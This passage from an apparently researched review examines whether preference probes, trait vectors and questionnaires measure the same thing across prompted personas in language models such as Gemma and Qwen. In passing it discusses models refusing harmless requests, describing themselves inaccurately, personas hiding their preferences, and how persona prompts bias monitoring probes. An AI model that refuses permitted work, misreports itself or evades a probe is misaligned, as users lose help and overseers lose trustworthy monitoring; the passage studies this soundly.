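Neither of the early studies ran a multi-group test, because neither had an acceptable model within each group. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) comes closest to testing invariance across personas. It used language models to simulate a population's questionnaire answers and compared the simulated men with the simulated women. The CFI was 0.954 for the configural model, 0.953 with equal loadings and 0.932 with equal intercepts. Equal intercepts also raised chi-square by 273 for 19 degrees of freedom. The study reports limited evidence for scalar invariance, but scalar invariance failed by the common rule that CFI should drop by no more than 0.01, which means that simulated men and women with the same level of the trait answered some items differently.

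It is unclear whether this bias is a fault. Real men and women with the same trait level also answer some questions differently, and a good simulation should reproduce this. The bias might be welcome to someone using the simulated data to develop a scale, but someone comparing the average traits of the two sets of personas would have to remove it.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared simulated people with real ones, varying both the language model and the information it received about each person. A configural test checked whether Big Five items formed the same groups in both. When the models received only demographic details, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b passed with every item included. DeepSeek V4-Flash passed after one reverse-scored openness item was removed, and Qwen 3.5 Plus passed only after more removals, including four reverse-scored agreeableness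 items. Qwen failed when it instead received people's results from experiments on heuristics and biases. Newer models can therefore reproduce the human grouping of items, but this depends on the persona's description as well as the model, and reverse-scored items still cause problems.

Nobody appears to have run the full sequence of invariance tests on characters as different as the Assistant and an evil persona. Even if the answers passed every test, a questionnaire study can only show that the same pattern of answers recurs in another population. It can't show whether a direction inside the network keeps its meaning, because the network does much more computation between the layer a probe reads and the answer. Suppose a persona prompt shifts the activations so that every probe reading falls by 0.8, and later layers cancel the shift before it affects any answer. The questionnaire would be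 perfectly invariant even though the probe was biased. Conversely, a character who hides its preferences can give misleading answers while the probe keeps working as before.

### Questionnaires written for language models

*Position* argues that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop new ones. It compares the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Models may still have stable traits of their own that human tests fail to measure. *A validity-guided workflow* points out that a collapsed factor structure may mean the questionnaire was wrong for the system, and suggests basing items on choices in concrete situations instead of abstract self-descriptions.

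In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, and looked for structure in the scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the second explained 12.0%. The first component correlated at more than 0.5 in absolute size with 32 of the 45 questionnaires, on subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure. Models at its high end tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with items that would make a respondent look good. These and four other rated properties of the items explained only 22% of the differences in how items related to the component, so its meaning is still unclear. But two models could get different empathy scores mainly because one more readily says that it has feelings.

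The same study also changed the framing of the questions. Prompting models to answer as a typical human reduced the variance between them by about 61%. Prompting them to answer as themselves, using whatever in their processing resembled the human experience, increased it by about 20%. The models' rankings on a score closely related to the main component were only somewhat similar under this second framing and the neutral one (a rank correlation of 0.48). These results show how much a few sentences of instruction can alter a comparison between models, though this was not an invariance test.

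Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras used half the runs for exploration, weighted so that each model counted once, and the other half for confirmation. The five resulting factors were responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None correlated reliably with the Big Five. Alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the congruence between the two halves' loadings was at least 0.957, where 1 means the loadings are proportional.

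The high congruence between the two halves is good evidence of a repeatable pattern in these models' answers, but weaker evidence that the pattern would recur in other models. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so the congruence partly reflects how consistently each model answers from one run to the next. In a harder test that left out each developer in turn, at least 90% of the items stayed on their original factors, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. Confirmatory fit was also poor, with a CFI of 0.646 for the more flexible of two statistical models.

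Like a transfer correlation, congruence doesn't change if all the loadings double, and it ignores intercepts. It can also be high by chance. If a scale's loadings are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, shuffling them at random gives an expected congruence of about 0.96 with the original order. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, therefore compares each congruence with the values that shuffled items produce. High congruence by chance is less of a problem for the five-factor solution, since most items should have loadings near zero on any one factor.

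Contreras then compared the models' descriptions of themselves with their behavior. He collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, had three language models rate them all, and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. Across models, the human ratings correlated with the language models' ratings at 0.51 on average, but with the self-reports at only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The correlation between self-reports and human ratings was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. For guardedness, on which the human ratings were most reliable, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. With only 25 models, the correlations for individual traits are imprecise, but the average is low enough to rule out good agreement.

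There seem to be stable constructs that human questionnaires miss, but the ones found with this questionnaire may be styles of self-description. The models' ranking on direct questions about a tendency was also unrelated to their ranking on questions where they chose what they would do in a scenario (average correlation −0.07).

This makes it harder to use stated ratings as an anchor for a preference probe. Contreras compared different models on general descriptions of themselves, whereas a preference study would ask one model, under several personas, about a specific task. Ratings of a specific task may well be more accurate, but their consistency wouldn't establish this. A researcher should therefore check them against behavior, for example by testing whether a persona that claims to love a task will choose it over ending the conversation. Asking another language model to judge the persona's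 enthusiasm is a less independent check than it looks. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.04).

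## Experiments that move a preference probe between prompted personas

Questionnaire studies look only at a model's answers, but Gilg and colleagues worked with activations. They fitted a preference probe for each of seven personas on Gemma-3-27B and applied each probe to the other six personas. The results fall between two extremes. Each probe should fail outside its own persona if the personas store preferences in unrelated ways, and should work for all seven if they use one common scale.

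### Choosing the personas

The choice of personas matters because a probe could easily transfer between two personas that like the same things. Gilg and colleagues started with 15 persona prompts and the unprompted Assistant, measured each one's utilities for the same 500 tasks, and grouped the personas by how similar their utilities were. They took one persona from each group, counting two personas as duplicates if their utilities correlated above 0.75. The final six are the mathematician, the slacker, the evil character, a contrarian, a strategist who wants influence and control, and Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience. Aura is used in place of a poet with very similar preferences (a correlation of 0.79).

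This procedure varies the personas' preferences, but the prompts still have a lot in common. Several state the character's tastes outright. The mathematician, for example, would "rather solve one hard problem than write a thousand words of prose", and Aura's prompt describes how it would choose between two tasks. Each character also has only one description, which is a worrying weakness given Noël's results.

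### The transfer matrix

Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe for each of seven personas, training it to predict utilities derived from that persona's choices from activations recorded under that persona's prompt. They then applied every probe to all seven personas on 1,000 held-out tasks and correlated its readings on each persona with that persona's utilities. Of the 49 correlations, seven are for probes applied to their own persona, and the other 42 measure transfer to a different persona.

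A transfer correlation can be positive even if the probe always predicts the Assistant's preferences. The Assistant and the mathematician both like mathematics, for example, so such a probe would partly predict the mathematician's preferences too. The study therefore compares each transfer correlation with a baseline, the correlation between the two personas' utilities. All 42 transfer correlations exceed their baselines. The most striking result is for the evil persona, whose utilities correlate at −0.146 with the Assistant's. A probe that always predicted the Assistant's preferences should have a slightly negative correlation with the evil persona's utilities, but the Assistant probe's correlation is +0.243.

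That result may be fragile. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tested the same evil character, a sadist named Damien Kross, with an earlier version of the Assistant probe and found a transfer correlation of −0.16. The earlier probe used layer 31 instead of 32, a token just after the end-of-turn token, and a different sample of tasks from the same five collections. Small changes of layer and token hardly matter for the Assistant persona, but some combination of these differences was enough to change the sign of the correlation for the sadist. In the earlier experiments, a probe trained on a milder villain predicted the sadist's utilities much better, with a correlation of 0.68.

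Across all 42 pairs, the average transfer correlation is about 0.44 and stays near that level from layer 25 to layer 53. A correlation of 0.44 corresponds to 19% of the variance in utilities, compared with about 75% for the Assistant probe on its own persona.

A probe's accuracy on its own persona is also a poor guide to how well it transfers. The contrarian's probe was the least accurate of the seven on its own persona but transferred best at every layer tested. The slacker's probe was the most accurate on its own persona and transferred worst. One of the slacker's favourite tasks was a true-or-false question about whether sharks are mammals, so its probe may mostly detect how little work a task involves. Such a probe would predict the slacker's choices very well but other personas' choices poorly.

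Transfer also depends on direction. For two personas A and B, the correlation between A's probe and B's utilities differs from the correlation between B's probe and A's utilities by a median of 0.19. The largest difference, 0.45, is between the evil persona and the mathematician. The baseline is the same in both directions, so it can't explain these differences. Some personas' utilities are harder to predict than others, which would produce some asymmetry even if all seven probes measured the same quantity. But then every probe would predict a given persona's utilities equally well, and the results for the contrarian and the slacker show that this isn't the case. The direction of any single asymmetry is probably weak evidence, because in the earlier report transfer from the villain to the Assistant was easier than the reverse at layer 31 and harder at layer 55.

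### Why the baseline is easy to beat

Suppose that a probe's readings under a new persona mix the utilities of the training persona, u_T, with the utilities of the persona being read, u_E:

reading = u_T + k u_E

Both sets of utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at ρ. The readings then correlate with the new persona's utilities at

(ρ + k) / √(1 + k² + 2kρ)

When k is zero, this correlation is ρ, the baseline, and any positive k gives a higher correlation. For the Assistant and the evil persona, ρ is −0.146, and setting k to 0.4 gives a correlation of 0.25, about what the Assistant probe achieved, but these readings would also correlate at 0.92 with the Assistant's utilities. A probe could therefore match the published result while giving the Assistant's preferences two and a half times as much weight as those of the persona we want to measure. Real readings also contain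 other errors, so the actual weight on the evil persona's preferences is probably somewhat higher than 0.4.

A probe could even beat the baseline without responding to the persona. Gilg and colleagues call the baseline an upper bound for a probe that only predicts the Assistant's preferences, but the bound is guaranteed only if the probe predicts them perfectly. Their probe's readings correlate with the Assistant's utilities at 0.87, so about a quarter of the variance in the readings is uncorrelated with those utilities. If that quarter correlated with the evil persona's preferences, the probe's correlation with the evil persona's utilities could be as high as 0.36, even if the persona prompt left every activation unchanged.

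This is unlikely to explain the whole matrix, since other experiments show that persona prompts change the readings, and that the evil persona even reverses the order of harmful and harmless tasks. A stricter baseline would still be useful, such as the correlation between the evil persona's utilities and the Assistant probe's readings on the Assistant's own activations. If the same probe does better on the evil persona's activations, the improvement must come from the persona prompt's effect on the activations.

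### Bias toward the training persona

Gilg and colleagues looked directly for the kind of mixture described above. They took the 30 ordered pairs in which neither persona is the Assistant, and asked whose utilities the readings resembled. They also repeated the comparison after statistically removing whatever the utilities of the persona being read could explain (a partial correlation). These are the averages:

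| Utilities compared with the readings | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Training persona | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Persona being read | 0.43 | – |
| Assistant | 0.38 | 0.29 |

When we apply the mathematician's probe to the slacker, the readings will typically reflect the mathematician's preferences more than the slacker's.

Regressing the probe's readings on both personas' utilities shows the size of the problem. If the two sets of utilities correlate at 0.2, roughly what the reported averages imply, the standardised weights are about 0.61 for the training persona's utilities and 0.31 for those of the persona being read. Suppose the probe was trained on the mathematician and is read on the slacker. If the mathematician prefers one of two tasks by a standard deviation and the slacker is indifferent, the preferred task's reading will be about 0.6 standard deviations higher. If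 only the slacker has that preference, the difference will be about 0.3.

This makes metric invariance doubtful. If utilities are a good substitute for preferences, the loading equals the correlation between readings and utilities multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations:

λ = r × SD(readings) / SD(preferences)

A probe might correlate at 0.87 with its own persona's utilities and at 0.43 with another persona's. The loadings would then be equal only if the ratio of standard deviations were about twice as large under the other persona. We can't rule this out from the utilities, because their unit is arbitrary, but nothing in how the probe is fitted would make the ratio rise to offset the lower correlation.

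Even equal loadings wouldn't remove the bias. Using more tasks doesn't average out errors that resemble the training persona's tastes. The mathematician likes nearly all mathematics problems, so a probe trained on that persona will tend to overstate the slacker's liking for nearly all of them. Averaging the readings over 500 such problems would give a precise but inflated estimate. Within a topic, the bias acts much like a shifted intercept, and its size and sign vary by topic.

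The resemblance to the training persona does not just reflect a general sense, shared by all personas, that some tasks are better than others. Gilg and colleagues argue that removing the read persona's utilities would also remove any such shared quality and leave a partial correlation near zero, whereas it is still 0.67. This isn't quite right, because those utilities also reflect the persona's own tastes and so measure the shared quality imperfectly. A simpler argument is that each pair of personas appears in both directions, so readings of a purely shared quality would, on average, resemble the training persona's utilities and the read persona's utilities equally. The actual figures are 0.67 for the training persona and 0.43 for the read persona.

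### No special pull toward the Assistant

Some people think of every persona as a mask worn by a single underlying agent, which they call the Shoggoth. Gilg and colleagues consider a version of this idea in which every persona keeps some of the Assistant's preferences. Probes trained on other personas might then pick up what the personas share, which would bias their readings toward the Assistant's preferences.

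The readings correlate with the Assistant's utilities at 0.38, but that could be because the Assistant's preferences lie near the middle of the set. The researchers calculated how much the readings resembled each persona's utilities after removing what the training persona's and the read persona's utilities could explain. The mathematician had the highest value, the Assistant was second and about level with Aura and the strategist, and only the evil persona had a negative value. We would expect the Assistant to stand out more if it were a hidden common core.

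This is evidence against a common core that has the Assistant's task preferences. The results are still compatible with an underlying agent that has different preferences, or none about these tasks. Because the readings lean toward the persona the probe was trained on, each probe needs a different correction. If they all leaned toward the Assistant, subtracting a single Assistant component might correct them for every persona.

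### Training on several personas

Fitting one probe to several personas should reduce the bias, because a feature that predicts only the mathematician's choices becomes less useful. Gilg and colleagues varied the number of training personas, and the probe's mean correlation with the utilities of a persona left out of training rose from 0.49 with one persona to 0.71 with four. They kept the total at 2,000 training tasks, so the improvement must come from the variety of personas.

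The same two figures appear in the earlier report *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, which used five personas: the Assistant, the sadist, the villain, a pragmatist from the American Midwest and an aesthete who finds mathematics repulsive. The figures therefore probably describe these five personas, not the seven in the transfer matrix. The earlier report also gives a correlation of 0.67 for three training personas, so most of the gain came before the fourth persona was added. A correlation of 0.71 means that the probe's readings account for about half of the variance in the utilities of a persona it wasn't trained on.

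Similar evidence exists for probes that detect deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) averaged a model's activations under each of several personas and found the main directions along which the personas differed. Probes that used only these directions generalised better to new datasets than probes trained on the full activations.

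Diversity helps the probe rank tasks, but it doesn't put the personas on a common scale, because the training utilities contain no information about how much each persona likes its work overall.

### Why the angle between probes settles little

The average cosine similarity between the seven personas' probes is only 0.09, an angle of about 85 degrees, whereas we might expect their weights to point in similar directions if they measured the same thing. The highest similarity is 0.31, between the strategist and the mathematician, and the slacker's probe is almost orthogonal to all the others. Two random directions in a 5,376-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero, so 0.09 is more than chance, but not by much in practical terms.

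Gilg and colleagues argue that this isn't evidence of different underlying features, because probes with very different weights can still give similar readings. Over a given set of tasks, the readings of two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ have a correlation of

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over those tasks. Cosine similarity is the same formula without Σ. If activations varied equally in all directions, and independently, the two would be equal. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others.

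Suppose activations consist of two numbers, which vary independently across tasks. The first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1.

| w₁ | w₂ | Cosine similarity | Correlation between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| (0.1, 1) | (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | 0 |

For the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), w₁ᵀΣw₂ is 100 − 1 = 99, and each probe's readings have a variance of 101, so the correlation is 99/101. The probes are orthogonal, but their readings agree almost perfectly because nearly all the variation is in the first number, to which both give a weight of 1. For the other two probes, w₁ᵀΣw₂ is −1 + 1 = 0, so their readings are uncorrelated even though their weights are almost parallel. The small difference between their weights is in the first number, where the activations vary most.

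So a cosine of 0.09 doesn't show that two personas represent preferences differently. But a high correlation between the probes' readings applies only to the activations used to compute Σ, and may not hold for others. If a persona prompt made the two numbers vary equally, the orthogonal probes' readings would no longer be correlated.

Σ also describes how tasks differ under one persona, not how a persona prompt shifts all of them together. Suppose a gloomy prompt lowers the second number by 10 for every task. The readings from weights (1, 1) fall by 10 and those from (1, −1) rise by 10, and both changes are about one standard deviation. The two probes still rank the tasks almost identically, but the first probe's readings suggest that the gloomy persona likes its work less than the Assistant does, while the second's suggest that it likes its work more.

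Two further comparisons would make the cosines easier to interpret. The first is to fit two probes to the same persona on separate halves of the tasks and compute the cosine between them. If it is also about 0.1, the low cosines between personas are not evidence of a difference, whereas 0.7 would mean they probably reflect a real one. The Assistant probes refitted without one task collection kept a cosine of about 0.7 or more with the original, which suggests a real difference, but these refits shared most of the original's training data and therefore much of its noise. The second, more direct comparison is to apply two personas' probes to the same activations and correlate the readings.

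### Trait vectors extracted again under each persona

Researchers often extract a trait vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as assertiveness, from the default Assistant and then use it for monitoring or steering. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper, extracts these vectors again under prompted personas. It finds that the vector for the same trait depends materially on the persona, and that the differences are consistent across traits and personas.

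Different vectors alone would be open to the same objection as a low cosine. But the paper also finds that the dissimilarities between vectors correspond to differences in how steering changes behavior and in how well probes work. If two vectors were different ways of reading the same feature, we wouldn't expect their dissimilarity to predict these differences. The paper concludes that probes and steering vectors may work less well as a model moves away from the standard Assistant.

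This contradicts the transfer matrix less than it seems to. Gilg and colleagues found that transfer is better than the baseline in every pair of personas, so something carries over between them, and the workshop paper shows that something also changes. A probe that gives twice as much weight to its training persona's preferences as to those of the persona it is reading would produce both results. The two studies also measure different things, since a trait like assertiveness is a way of behaving and a utility is a score for a task.

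If a persona changes the vectors for many traits in a similar way, a researcher might be able to estimate that change from a few well-understood traits and use it to correct a preference probe. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

Gilg and colleagues have also become more cautious about how much personas share. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 revision, they write instead that "some preference information transfers across the prompted personas we test". The weaker wording fits the results better, because with an average transfer correlation of 0.44, a probe trained on one persona leaves most of the variance in another persona's utilities unexplained.

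### Steering choices under each persona

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices to test whether the model uses the information that a probe reads, which a correlation can't show. They showed the model two tasks, added the Assistant probe's direction to the activations at one task's tokens, and subtracted it at the other's. The added vector was never longer than 6% of the activations' average length. They used 150 pairs of tasks and showed each pair in both orders.

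Averaged over the six prompted personas, the model chose a task about 5% of the time with the strongest push against it and about 95% of the time with the strongest push in its favour. The change was at least 81 percentage points for every persona. Pushing only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. Under the Assistant, pushing along a random direction of the same length had no effect. Gilg and colleagues chose the 6% limit after looking at the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the exact limit.

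The effect is also far larger than in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, where steering changed choices by about 17% on tasks the model was already unsure about. This is probably because the earlier experiment used the probe from layer 31, and later tests found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26, with a peak at 23. The 42 transfer correlations come from layer 32, so the probe that steers choices well isn't the one whose readings transfer with a correlation of 0.44, although both were fitted to the Assistant.

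On Qwen-3.5-122B, steering had no comparable effect. The probe predicted utilities even better than Gemma's did (0.946 against 0.874 at the layers used for steering), but pushing along its direction changed choices by at most 6 percentage points at any of six layers. Pushes up to 40 times as strong had little more effect. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and Gilg and colleagues cite other work in which steering a single direction is less effective on such models. The steering method may therefore be why the experiment failed, but we still have no causal evidence that Qwen uses the information the probe picks up.

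On Gemma, steering along the probe's direction shifts choices the same way under all seven personas. This rules out one serious worry about configural invariance, which is that the probe correlates with an evil persona's preferences only because it picks up something that accompanies them, such as the vocabulary of the tasks the persona likes. If that were the case, we wouldn't expect steering to change the persona's choices.

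However, it says nothing about intercepts. In Thurstone's model of choice, suppose that a push of size c raises the value of one task by κc and lowers the value of the other by the same amount. The chance of choosing task A over task B is then

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B + 2κc) / s )

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two values. If a persona prompt raises or lowers every task's value by a constant, the constant cancels out of μ_A − μ_B. If the prompt shifts every probe reading by w·δ without affecting how much the persona likes anything, the formula doesn't change either. Both kinds of persona would respond to steering in exactly the same way. Pushing only one task doesn't help, because the choice is still relative to the other task.

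Steering doesn't establish equal loadings either. The loading describes how far the probe's reading moves when the preference changes, whereas steering measures how far choices move when we change the activations. Even that effect is hard to compare across personas, because the data give us only κ/s, so a persona that chooses more erratically will seem to respond less. When both tasks were harmless, steering one of them upward had little effect under the Assistant, which already likes most ordinary tasks, but under the evil persona it raised the chance of choosing that task above 70%. This difference may only be a ceiling effect, since the Assistant had less room to like the task more.

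The model doesn't need this direction to make its choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's activations while the model was choosing, only 1% to 2% of the choices changed, fewer than when they removed a random direction. The most natural explanation is that the model represents preferences along many directions. A persona prompt could change what the model prefers through another direction while the probe's reading hardly moved, and steering along this direction can't rule that out.

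### Does the probe track compliance with the persona prompt?

The probe might measure how well a task fits the persona prompt rather than preference. When a prompt tells the model to play a mathematician who hates creative writing, the model can follow the instructions by choosing geometry. A direction that represents this fit would predict the choices of the mathematician, the slacker and the evil character, so the probe would transfer across all three personas without representing what any of them likes.

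One of the study's own results makes this suggestion plausible. Gilg and colleagues also steered the model while it answered open-ended questions, including self-reflection questions. Under the evil persona, steering in the positive direction on the self-reflection questions raised an automated judge's rating of evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the Assistant, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, regardless of steering. The contrarian also seemed to become more contrarian. We would expect this pattern if the direction meant "do what the persona prompt asks".

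The researchers' main reply is that steering made the evil persona choose whichever task's tokens received a positive push, including helpful tasks it was prompted to despise. If the direction increased compliance, the push should have sent the persona toward the harmful task regardless of which task's tokens received it. Steering also worked when the researchers moved the evil prompt out of the message containing the tasks and into an earlier turn. The chance of choosing a task then ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when everything was in one message.

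They add that the probe never saw a persona prompt in training, so training didn't reward it for detecting compliance with one. They admit that this is a plausibility argument, not a result, since a compliance feature could still correlate with the Assistant's preferences. They also point to characters built into a model's weights, where there is no persona prompt to comply with, and to prompts that give two conflicting preferences without specifying which takes priority.

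Together these replies make a simple compliance account unlikely, but they are weaker against the version where the direction marks individual tasks as suitable for the current character. Pushing a helpful task up along the direction might then make the model treat it as something the evil character would do, so the model would choose it while still trying to stay in character. Because the persona prompts consist largely of statements about what the character likes, a direction that tracks what suits the character would give almost the same readings as one that tracks what the character likes.

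A reader of the earlier report suggested that the probe might instead detect which content is likely to appear in the model's reply. The author answered that the probe reads prompts containing a single task, so there are no alternatives to compare. That is a good reply for the probe readings, but it doesn't apply to the steering experiments, where the prompt contains two tasks and steering could simply draw the model's attention to one of them. Gilg and colleagues concede that they haven't ruled out every explanation involving instruction-following or task salience.

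An experiment could separate these accounts by telling the mathematician to pick the task it enjoys less. If the probe tracks instructions, or what the model is about to write, the comedy scene should now get the higher reading. If it tracks what the mathematician likes, geometry should still get the higher reading, even though the model chooses the comedy scene.

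## Experiments that hold the item fixed and change the context

Telling the mathematician to pick the task it enjoys less would keep the task the same and change only its context. Several published experiments work this way, usually with pairs of items. They take readings for a harmful task and a benign one in two contexts, for example, and ask whether the difference between the readings has changed. In the factor model, the difference in context g is

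y_h − y_b = λ_g (η_h − η_b) + (ε_h − ε_b)

where h stands for the harmful task and b for the benign one. Both readings contain the intercept, so it cancels, and a prompt that shifts every reading by the same amount has no effect on the difference. Changes in the loading can stretch or shrink the difference, but can't reverse it as long as the loading stays positive. If the errors average out over many pairs, a change of sign can't come from a uniform shift.

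A change in the difference between two readings could still come from a shift that affects only one kind of item. Suppose the Assistant's readings are −1 for the harmful task and 1 for the benign one, so the difference (harmful minus benign) is −2. A gloomy prompt that lowers both readings by 0.8 leaves the difference at −2. But a prompt full of violent language might raise the readings for harmful tasks by 3, only because they share its vocabulary, and leave the benign ones alone. The difference would then be +1, even though the persona values both tasks as the Assistant does. Adding more pairs wouldn't help, because every pair would contain a harmful task with the same error.

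### Harmful and benign tasks under the evil persona

Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each one as a harmless request on the same topic. For every request, they supplied a compliant reply as if Gemma had written it, and read the Assistant probe at the end of the reply. Under the Assistant persona, readings averaged 4.52 lower for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Under the evil persona's prompt, they averaged 1.15 higher.

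To check whether the wording of the conversation could explain this, the researchers again compared the result with a text-encoder probe, since an encoder doesn't play a character. The encoder probe's difference went from −3.23 to −1.01, shrinking by more than two thirds but keeping its sign. If Gemma's difference had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have ended at about −1.4. By this rough estimate, wording could account for a little over half of the change in Gemma's readings, but not for the change of sign.

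The flip occurs only on Gemma at the end of the reply. On Qwen, and on Gemma at the end of the user's message, the difference shrinks under the evil persona but doesn't change sign. The Aura persona, which isn't prompted to enjoy cruelty, also shrinks the difference, at both positions and on both models.

The position matters because Gilg and colleagues fitted the Gemma probe at the end of the user's message. At that position, the probe still scores benign tasks higher than harmful ones, which is probably the wrong sign for this character, because harmful requests were by far the same evil character's favourite topic in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. The probe scores harmful tasks higher only at the end of a reply, where it may be detecting something else, such as whether the reply is in character. A helpful reply is out of character for someone who despises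 helping, so a probe sensitive to that would score harmful replies higher under the evil prompt and benign ones higher under the Assistant.

We also cannot compare the sizes of the two differences. The evil persona's +1.15 is about a quarter as large as the Assistant's −4.52, but that ratio would reflect the relative strength of the persona's preference for harm and the Assistant's preference against it only if the loadings were equal.

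The probe also separates true statements from false ones, although it was not trained on truth. Gilg and colleagues used commonsense claims that both models had judged correctly all three times. Gemma's readings at the end of the user's message were about 1.9 standard deviations higher for true claims than for false ones. When the prompt described the model as a compulsive liar, they were 1.84 standard deviations lower for true claims than for false ones. The changes on Qwen were smaller. The text encoder control rules out less here, because a prompt telling the model to lie also reversed the encoder probe's ordering of true and false claims, so a reversal on truth can come from the text of the conversation alone.

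Statements of political opinion gave mixed results. On Qwen, the difference between left-wing and right-wing statements had opposite signs under the Democrat and Republican prompts. On Gemma, the difference was large under the Democrat prompt and close to zero under the Republican one.

### Prompted likes and dislikes

A simpler experiment changes one preference at a time. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used prompts stating that Gemma loved or hated one of eight subjects, including cheese, cats and rainy weather, with six tasks about each. The study measured how much each prompt changed Gemma's probability of choosing a task and the probe's reading for that task. The two changes correlated at 0.95 on tasks about the subject named in the prompt, and at 0.65 across all tasks. Gilg and colleagues also report a correlation of about 0.95 for prompts such as "you adore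 cheese", and found the same pattern on Qwen.

The correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Half the prompts express a liking and half a dislike, so the points probably fall into two groups, and a probe that got only the direction of each change right could still have a very high correlation. The measure is also a change in a single reading rather than a difference between two, so the intercept doesn't cancel. Suppose "you adore cheese" raises every reading because it is cheerful, and "you hate cheese" lowers every reading because it isn't. The readings for cheese tasks would then rise and fall with the model's choices just because of the tone. Readings for unrelated tasks would also move, without any matching change in choices, which could partly explain why the correlation across all tasks is lower.

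Two harder versions of the experiment largely control for tone. In one, the prompt combines a like and a dislike, such as loving cheese and finding maths tedious, or the reverse. The task might be a maths problem about cheese. Both prompts contain one warm statement and one cold one, so their tone is about the same. Over 48 such prompts, the correlation was 0.88.

The other version used ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence, which gave the character either an interest or an aversion. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe ranked the task that matched the interest first out of 50, and in the other four it ranked that task second. Shifting all 50 readings equally wouldn't change the ranking. On Qwen, the matching task came first in 26 of 28 comparisons, and both failures involved the same maths problem.

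These results make it unlikely that the probe measures only the topic of the task or the mood of the prompt. They don't show whether it measures liking a task or recognising that the task matches an interest stated in the prompt.

### Factuality over the course of a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, applied a similar design to truth. They used two kinds of yes-or-no questions. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, have the same answer whatever the conversation is about. Context-relevant questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), are about the conversation's topic. They gave Gemma-3-27B each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. They then trained a linear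 probe (logistic regression) on the activations for the generic questions to separate factual from non-factual answers.

Their margin score adds up a paired difference over all the questions:

margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

Here φ is the probe's reading, q is a question, a⁺ is its factual answer, and a⁻ is its non-factual answer. The margin is negative if the probe tends to give non-factual answers higher readings than factual ones.

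In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed. The margin on generic questions outside the probe's training set fell sharply after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers behaved the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one, so they refitted the factuality probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions, labelled by the truth in both cases. They used this more robust version in the later experiments.

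Next they inserted two conversations into Gemma's context as if it had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but it became negative on questions about consciousness or chakras, even with the robust probe. It is debatable whether "no" is the factual answer to a question about a model's qualia, but the chakra questions are less ambiguous.

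There was also some intercept bias. Lampinen and colleagues plotted factual and non-factual answers separately, and the plots show that the consciousness conversation lowered the readings for both. This doesn't affect the margin, but it would affect an alarm with a fixed threshold.

The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly in each context.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
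|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Both conversations changed Gemma's answers on the topic under discussion but left its general knowledge almost intact, and the margins followed the same pattern. A conversation about consciousness that Gemma itself took part in had a similar effect to the inserted conversation. In a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn.

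However, the readings and the answers don't always change together. Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies. This raised the margin on chakra questions much of the way back, though not above zero. It also reduced the margin on generic questions, but accuracy on them stayed at about 95%.

A strange idea in the context had much less effect on its own. After Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story for the user about a civilisation inside the sun, as the user had requested, the margin on questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model that gains consciousness changed it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. This suggests that the role Gemma was playing mattered more than the subject matter.

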